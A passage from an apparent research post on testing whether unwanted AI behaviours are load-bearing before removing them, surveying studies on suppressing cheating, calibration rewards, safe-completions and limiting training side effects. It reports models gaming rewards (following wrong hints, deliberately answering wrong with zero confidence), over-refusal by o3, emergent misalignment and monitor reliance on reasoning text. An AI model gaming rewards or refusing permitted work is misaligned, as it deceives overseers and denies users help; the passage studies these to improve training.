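| Facts after the question | 77.8 | 67.8 | 48.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.6% | 74.8% | 77.5% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 9.48 | 9.56 | 9.10 |

MMLU fell by only about 1 point, so a developer who checked nothing else would probably stop there. When the facts came after the question, the score fell by almost 30 points. The control accounts for 10 of these, which leaves a load of about 20. For Hitler alone, the score fell from 84.8 to 50.6 with the control and to 45.6 with calm training, so further training of either kind accounts for about 34 of the 39 points lost.

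The control also changes how to interpret the ability scores. Gautam and colleagues write that every trained version stayed within 3 points of the original model on MMLU, but the control fell by 3.8. Calm training did better than the control on MMLU but worse on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts.

The 20 points may not come from losing the distress. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to respond cooperatively under pressure, which made it more willing to play a role when the prompt seemed to ask for one. The same tendency might explain why misleading arguments swayed it 14.4 points more often. If they are right, the damage comes from the cooperative tendency that replaced the distress. Running the same attack on Soligo and colleagues' calmer model would help test this, since that model lost its distress through a different kind of training. A replication would be useful in any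 case, because an earlier post by Shah reported no significant change when the facts came after the question.

The behaviour may not need removing from later models. Dhoot and Shah tried the same rejections on Gemma 4 and found much less frustration and no self-deletion. When they replaced its first six replies with frustrated ones, the replies it wrote next were much calmer, whereas Gemma 3 had carried on in the same tone. Gemma 4's visible replies did become somewhat more frustrated while its written reasoning stayed dispassionate, though this result has wide error bars. Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed, so their results can't show whether the change made the model worse in other ways.

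### Telling damage by the method from loss of function

A planted fault makes it easier to separate these two kinds of harm, because the model worked before the fault was added. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given the answer, the models chose the hinted option even though it was wrong. The researchers then tried several ways to remove the cheating, using the same number of prompts and updates for each.

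Supervised fine-tuning used correct reasoning on questions with hints. Gradient ascent made the cheating examples less probable, while also training on normal answers to questions without hints. GRPO is the kind of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1, here with a reward for the right answer and a penalty for the hinted one. The exploit rate is the share of questions that a model gets right without the hint but switches to the hinted answer when it sees one. Each group of three figures gives accuracy without the hint, accuracy with it and the exploit rate:

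| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting the fault | 53.8%, 42.9%, 19.8% | 57.5%, 43.0%, 26.1% |
| With the fault | 46.8%, 9.7%, 71.9% | 45.5%, 14.0%, 70.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.4%, 45.6%, 3.9% | 57.2%, 51.1%, 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning to correct partial cheats | 47.0%, 44.8%, 4.7% | 56.8%, 48.5%, 8.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.5%, 0.7%, 0.6% | 56.8%, 31.8%, 44.7% |
| GRPO | 25.1%, 1.3%, 74.8% | 56.1%, 50.8%, 6.6% |
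| GRPO after fine-tuning | 40.8%, 41.6%, 1.3% | 56.0%, 48.6%, 7.2% |
| PEARL | 49.7%, 48.1%, 1.6% | 58.7%, 55.4%, 2.0% |

Gradient ascent gave Qwen3-4B the lowest exploit rate, 0.6%, but the model then got only 0.7% of the questions with hints right. Random guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so the model had largely stopped giving usable answers. A developer who tracked only the exploit rate would have chosen this result, which was the worst in the table. If the fault had been a natural habit, a developer might also have concluded from the loss of accuracy that the model's performance depended on it.

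It is better to compare methods that remove the fault about equally well. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO after fine-tuning left an exploit rate of 1.3%, and PEARL, the researchers' own method, left 1.6%. Accuracy without hints was 8.9 points lower with GRPO than with PEARL. Both models had almost stopped cheating, so the difference in accuracy must come from the training method rather than from the loss of the cheating.

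The same approach works for a behaviour that nobody planted. The developer removes it in two ways, each with its own placebo arm. A loss that appears with only one method is probably damage from that method. A loss of similar size with both is more likely to come from removing the behaviour, although two methods can share a side effect.

The models already had some of this planted fault before the extra training, when they followed wrong hints on about a fifth to a quarter of the questions they could otherwise answer. Most of the methods reduced the rate to well below that starting level. Some willingness to accept a hint may be useful when the hint is right, but all the hints in the suppression data and in these measures were wrong, so the results can't show whether the models had also stopped using correct ones.

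### Testing whether the removal lasts

The study tested durability with two kinds of further training. The harsher one used more examples of cheating. After 2,000 of them, the exploit rate on GPT-OSS-20B rose from 5.9% to 35.5% for supervised fine-tuning, from 6.6% to 36.3% for GRPO and from 2.0% to 21.8% for PEARL. But on Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after the same number of examples.

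The milder test used 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning without cheating, which is closer to what a developer would do next. On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate still roughly doubled, to 11.1% for supervised fine-tuning, 12.4% for GRPO and 4.1% for PEARL. A trial that stopped after the first measurement would not have detected this increase.

On Qwen3-4B, training on the same reasoning data cut the exploit rate of the model that GRPO had failed to fix from 74.8% to 5.2%, and doubled its accuracy without hints to 50.8%. Ordinary training seems to have removed most of the exploiting that the suppression was meant to remove. A useful control would have been to give the same reasoning training to a model that still had the fault and had received no suppression, because the suppression method may contribute little to a low final exploit rate.

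The researchers also introduced a broader fault by training GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety data cut this rate to 3.8%, but it rose to 14.8% after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2%. For all the methods tested, further training on ordinary reasoning did not bring the fault back.

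PEARL's advantage probably comes from training the model to recover after it has started misbehaving. The researchers save responses in which the model misbehaves and cut each one off at a random point. During reinforcement learning, the model has to continue some of these partial responses as well as start from fresh prompts, and only its continuation affects the reward. Without the partial responses, a model that has mostly stopped misbehaving would rarely encounter the situations it still handles badly. Soligo and colleagues' calmer Gemma wasn't trained this way, which may be why 38% of its continuations stayed frustrated. Nobody has yet reported trying PEARL on Gemma's distress.

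When a behaviour comes back, its cause may have been there all along, so after further training the developer has to measure again how much the model's other behaviour depends on it.

### Behaviours that appear only after particular training

A trial can also bring out behaviours that neither the original model nor the placebo arm shows. Hahm and colleagues, whose character Ducky linked rubber-duck explanations with discouraging friendships, created two more characters that each link a pair of traits. One likes owls and acacia trees, and the other is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Models trained on documents about these characters showed the unwanted behaviours 0% of the time until the researchers fine-tuned them on the other trait in the pair.

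Fine-tuning on a similar behaviour mostly failed to reveal the link. Qwen3.5-9B talked of conquering humanity in 10% of responses after Hahm and colleagues trained it to be interested in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, and in none after they trained it to be interested in artificial intelligence. Across the three characters, training on similar behaviours brought out the unwanted behaviour in 0% to 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% for training on the matching behaviour.

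The trial therefore has to train the model towards the same replacement behaviour as the full run. If the trial replaces distress with brisk, technical replies but the full run replaces it with warm reassurance, a behaviour linked to warmth would not appear until the full run.

The links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and rubber-duck explanations, which they confirmed by having a language model check them all. After fine-tuning on the explanations alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses. The equivalent third behaviours of the other two characters appeared in 71% and 100% of responses. Searching the training data for texts containing both the trained behaviour and the surprising one would therefore have found nothing.

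Before training, a developer can prompt the model to show the intended replacement behaviour and run the full set of tests on the prompted model. This first check takes less compute than a training trial. Prompts alone can bring out a hidden behaviour linked to the trained one, as they did with Ducky. For the other two characters, the hidden behaviour appeared at rates of 47% and 56%, and the same prompts had no such effect on a model that had not seen the documents. Steering towards the trained behaviour also brought out the hidden one, but only at certain layers and strengths. This still happened after the researchers subtracted the direction for the hidden behaviour, so comparing the two directions would not have ruled out a link.

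Neither check helps if the tests don't cover the behaviour that appears, and few developers would think to test a science tutor for whisky recommendations. Pope and colleagues have a method for finding unexpected differences between two models that doesn't require a list of behaviours in advance. Using it to compare the target arm with the placebo arm, instead of the original model, should exclude most differences that any further training would have produced.

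## Deciding whether to remove, replace or keep the behaviour

The tests for whether a behaviour is load-bearing can disagree. For example, a word ban may leave accuracy unchanged while a training trial lowers it. The training trial should usually count for most, because it comes closest to what the developer intends to do. It deserves that weight only if it included a placebo arm and actually removed the behaviour. The way the results disagree also gives clues about what the behaviour does:

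| Results | Likeliest reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmless, trial training harmful | The training damaged something else, or the block left much of the behaviour in place | Count how much survived the block, then train the behaviour away by a second method with its own placebo arm |
| Ablation harmful, blocking harmless | The internal cause supports something besides the visible behaviour | Ablate again, but put the original words back |
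| Blocking harmful, trial training harmless | The model learned another way to do the same work, or the block was disruptive in itself | Block equally common neutral words, and retest the trained model on harder tasks |
| Accuracy unchanged, monitoring worse | The behaviour told the monitor something that the model didn't need | Try a stronger monitor, to see whether the information is gone or only harder to read |
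| Average unchanged, one group of tasks worse | The load depends on context, or the drop is chance | Repeat the test on new tasks from that group |
| No loss anywhere, but wide margins of error | The tests were too small to settle the question | Decide how large a loss would matter, then add enough questions to rule it out |

### Measuring how far training has moved the model

If blocking a habit does no harm but training it away does, the developer can check how far the training moved the model from the original. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text:

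drift = average of ln(original model's probability ÷ new model's probability), over text that the original model writes

Suppose the original model opens 80% of its answers with a hedge. If the new model opens 60% with one, the drift at that point is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) = 0.09. If it opens only 20% with one, the drift is 0.83.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For the same gain on the new task, supervised fine-tuning lost much more ability on unrelated tests than reinforcement learning did. Under both methods, how far a copy drifted from the original model on the new task predicted this loss, accounting for 71% of its variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52, which would account for only about 27%. Drift is therefore a useful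 warning sign, but it can't replace a direct test of the abilities that matter.

If the target arm of a trial drifted much further than the placebo arm, the placebo probably didn't capture all the damage from training, and the measured load may be too high. The developer can repeat the removal with a method that changes the model less and see whether the loss shrinks. Removing a frequent habit itself causes some drift, so it helps to measure drift on prompts where the original model rarely showed the habit.

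### The options

Removing the behaviour outright makes sense when a trial rules out any loss that would matter, including any loss to monitors. Preference training against Gemma's distress came fairly close to meeting this standard, since it did not reduce any measured ability.

If the behaviour helps only in some contexts, the developer can try to keep it there and remove it elsewhere. The effects of training don't always stay within the intended contexts, as happened when OpenAI's goblins spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality. An instruction is easier to confine because the application can add it only in certain contexts.

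A developer who knows what function the behaviour serves can supply that function in another way before removing the behaviour. The order matters because the developer can compare the replacement with the original only while both exist.

Changing the earlier training that produced the behaviour is attractive when a developer has traced the behaviour to a particular reward or set of examples, and when later models would otherwise inherit it. This does not fix the model already in use, which may need a temporary measure such as a system prompt.

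If some text is unpleasant or confusing for users but informative to a monitor, the developer can hide it from users and leave the model unchanged. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers who build chat interfaces not to show users the raw reasoning, and the response format has a separate field for a summary. A monitor can still read the full reasoning. Hiding doesn't work for hedges in the answer, which are useful only if users see them.

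Finally, the developer can keep the behaviour, which is reasonable if it bothers few people or if every way of removing it does more harm than good.

### Replacing hedges with a confidence score

A numerical confidence score could do the work of a hedge in fewer words. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give one by a method called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

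reward = y − (q − y)²

As in the Brier score, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, the reward is 0.96 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

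The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. With an ordinary reward for correct answers, accuracy was 63.0% and calibration error was 0.37, about what a model would get by always claiming certainty. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, RLCR was slightly more accurate than the ordinary reward, and its calibration error was much lower but still high, at 0.21 compared with 0.46.

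Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis, and used less than half as many tokens.

Replacements can have side effects too. In a mathematics version of the experiment, a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR improved calibration but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

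Doubling the weight on the calibration term also changes the expected reward for an honest answer to p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model then earns more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, for a reward of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this in a 3-billion-parameter model. On the hardest questions in a similar dataset, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with the RLCR reward and 9.6% with the doubled weight. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled weight reduced accuracy to almost zero. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

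A confidence score might also replace "I don't know", with the application withholding any answer that scores below a set threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* shows that the RLCR reward is twice the average score a model would get across all possible thresholds, so one trained model could serve applications with different tolerances for error. Adding unanswerable problems to training is another way to preserve abstention.

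These experiments added a score but did not remove existing hedges. Before removing them, a developer still needs to check that readers catch as many errors with the score as they did with the hedges.

### Replacing flat refusals with partial answers

A flat refusal withholds harmless help along with dangerous details. In 2025, OpenAI moved from flat refusals to "safe-completions", which give as much help as its safety policy allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with two questions about setting off fireworks material from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but OpenAI's o3 model refused the one that sounded malicious and answered the other in full. Its refusals depended more on how the request sounded than on how dangerous the answer would be.

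The new reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, a full answer to a risky request scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.20. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, so its reward is 0.10. A general explanation without the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety, so its reward is 0.57. The helpfulness score also counts safer alternatives and a clear reason for refusing, so the model can raise its reward even when it can't answer at all.

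To test the change, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model with the same data and the same amount of safety training. They differed only in whether that training taught refusals or safe completions, so the comparison controls for the effects of training itself. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Human reviewers, mostly without knowing OpenAI's policy, compared the two on 2,000 prompts. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They also found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

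The human comparisons are better evidence than the automatic ratings, which probably exaggerate the gain on malicious prompts. Helpfulness on those prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but a flat refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so adding such advice to a refusal raises the score by definition.

The new version was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activities, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly less severe. Flat refusals may therefore have been load-bearing for those requests. OpenAI's revised policy still calls for a refusal when the user states a clear intent to do harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps the model's decision to refuse and changes only the wording, to make it more explanatory and constructive.

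### Limiting side effects during training

A developer who decides to train the behaviour away can also try to stop the training from changing anything else. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this in *Selective Generalization*, using two experiments. In one, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects. In the other, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions in which users proposed only correct answers. The model got better at mathematics but also began agreeing with users who were wrong.

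Each method could use a small set of examples of good behaviour. The medical experiment had about 300 examples, and those in the mathematics experiment showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the good examples to the training data | Did not prevent the side effects; giving the examples more weight helped but hurt the task |
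| KL penalty | Penalises drift from the original model on the good examples | Among the best for medicine, promising for mathematics |
| Representation constraint | Keeps activations on the good examples close to the original's | Promising for mathematics |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each weight update that would affect the good examples | Best balance for mathematics |
| Safe LoRA | Restricts weight changes to directions associated with alignment | Poor |
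| Direct preference optimisation | Trains on pairs of good and bad responses alongside the task | Among the best for medicine |
| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the good behaviour in separate sets of weight changes | Poor |

In reply to a comment, one of the researchers suggests that the KL penalty did better than mixing because mixing taught the model to imitate the good examples. These came from another source, and some were good only in comparison with a worse response. The penalty used the same text but kept the model's probabilities for it close to their starting values, which would make it harder for the model to drift away from good behaviour in general.

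No method avoided the trade-off between learning the task and preserving good behaviour. The mathematics results varied a lot across six training runs, so their ranking of the methods is uncertain. The model stopped agreeing with wrong mathematical answers only when the examples covered the same kind of mathematics.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that a KL penalty can also limit what a model learns from its intended training. When they trained a model on subtly harmful legal advice, the penalty cut misaligned responses to general questions from 25.3% to 2.2%, but it also cut the harmful legal advice the training was meant to teach from 22.7% to 8.7%. When they trained the model on arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, it reached 30% to 38% accuracy without the penalty and learned nothing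 with it. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese.

The drawback may be so large partly because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training data itself, so it opposed the change they wanted, whereas Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate examples. Mixing in safety examples selected to counter misalignment worked best overall in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, with as little as 5% extra data.

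In *Inoculation Adapters*, however, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the KL penalty did worst of the four existing methods they tested across nine experiments, even at the best strength for each experiment. They argue that earlier tests made the penalty look better than it is because the model only had to learn something narrow and keep everything else the same. A method that prevents all generalisation will do well on such tests. In their experiments, the wanted change also had to generalise to new subjects, which the penalty hindered.

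A KL penalty on general prompts may therefore suit a developer who wants to remove hedges from cooking advice but keep them everywhere else. If the developer wants to remove them everywhere, the penalty would help preserve them, so it would be better to apply it only to prompts that the original model answered without hedging.

### A worked decision about hedging

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It adds a standard disclaimer to 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so the disclaimer doesn't help readers tell them apart. It also writes "I'm not sure" on 80 of the 800 right answers and 120 of the 200 wrong ones.

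The developer runs a trial of three options: removing the disclaimer, removing all hedging, and replacing all hedging with a confidence score. A placebo arm keeps the hedges. In a reader test, people rely on 90% of plain answers and 10% of those marked "I'm not sure", and they ignore the disclaimer. They think plain answers are 90% likely to be right and the uncertain ones 50%.

The version with a score gets 10 more questions wrong. It marks 70 right answers and 130 wrong ones as "40% sure" and the rest as "90% sure". Readers take these numbers at face value and treat the two groups as they treated uncertain and plain answers. The results per 1,000 answers are:

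| | Placebo (hedges kept) | Disclaimer removed | All hedging removed | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that annoy readers | 180 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that readers rely on | 84 | 84 | 180 | 85 |
| Right answers that readers check needlessly | 144 | 144 | 80 | 135 |
| Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.118 |
| Total cost | 1,164 | 1,054 | 1,920 | 1,045 |

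The developer calculates the total by counting each annoying answer and each needless check as 1, and each wrong answer that a reader relies on as 10. The total leaves out the calibration figures because it already counts the harm from poor calibration, which comes from readers trusting wrong answers or checking answers needlessly. The calibration figures are still worth reporting because they don't depend on the choice of 1 and 10.

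Removing all the hedging reduces annoyance the most but more than doubles the number of errors that readers rely on. The disclaimer option and the score option are too close to rank, since a single extra error changes the total by 10. The developer removes only the disclaimer because that requires a smaller change to the model.

The weight of 10 is a judgement, so the developer checks whether a different weight would change the decision. Compared with removing only the disclaimer, removing all hedging prevents 30 annoying answers and 64 needless checks but adds 96 errors that readers rely on. It would be better only if each of those errors mattered less than about one annoying answer. That might be true for an app that suggests names for pets, but not for one that answers medical questions.

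### When testing costs more than it saves

Many unwanted behaviours are not load-bearing, so testing them all thoroughly would be wasteful. A training trial may need many runs, as well as people to design the tests and read the outputs.

Waiting is also risky, because a habit left in place can spread when later models learn from earlier outputs, as OpenAI's goblins did.

The goblins were only a nuisance, but some faults do real harm while they remain. When Yuan and colleagues tested prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was trained with safe-completions, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a developer who kept flat refusals until they had ruled out every possible side effect would have left users with the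 more dangerous failures for longer.

A rough rule is that a test is worth running if:

chance that the behaviour is load-bearing × chance that the test detects it × cost of the loss > cost of the test + cost of the delay

Suppose removing a load-bearing behaviour would cost $200,000, a test would detect such a behaviour 80% of the time, and testing and delay together would cost $10,000. If a verbal tic has a 2% chance of being load-bearing, testing it saves $3,200 on average, which is less than the $10,000 cost. If a habit of double-checking calculations has a 30% chance, testing it saves $48,000 on average, so the test is worth running.

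Removing a load-bearing behaviour does less harm if the developer can quickly undo the change, as Anthropic did with its word limits for Claude Code. This helps only if someone notices the harm. Users complain when answers get worse, but they can't tell when a monitor starts missing more cheating. A behaviour that a monitor might rely on is therefore worth testing even if it seems unlikely to be load-bearing.
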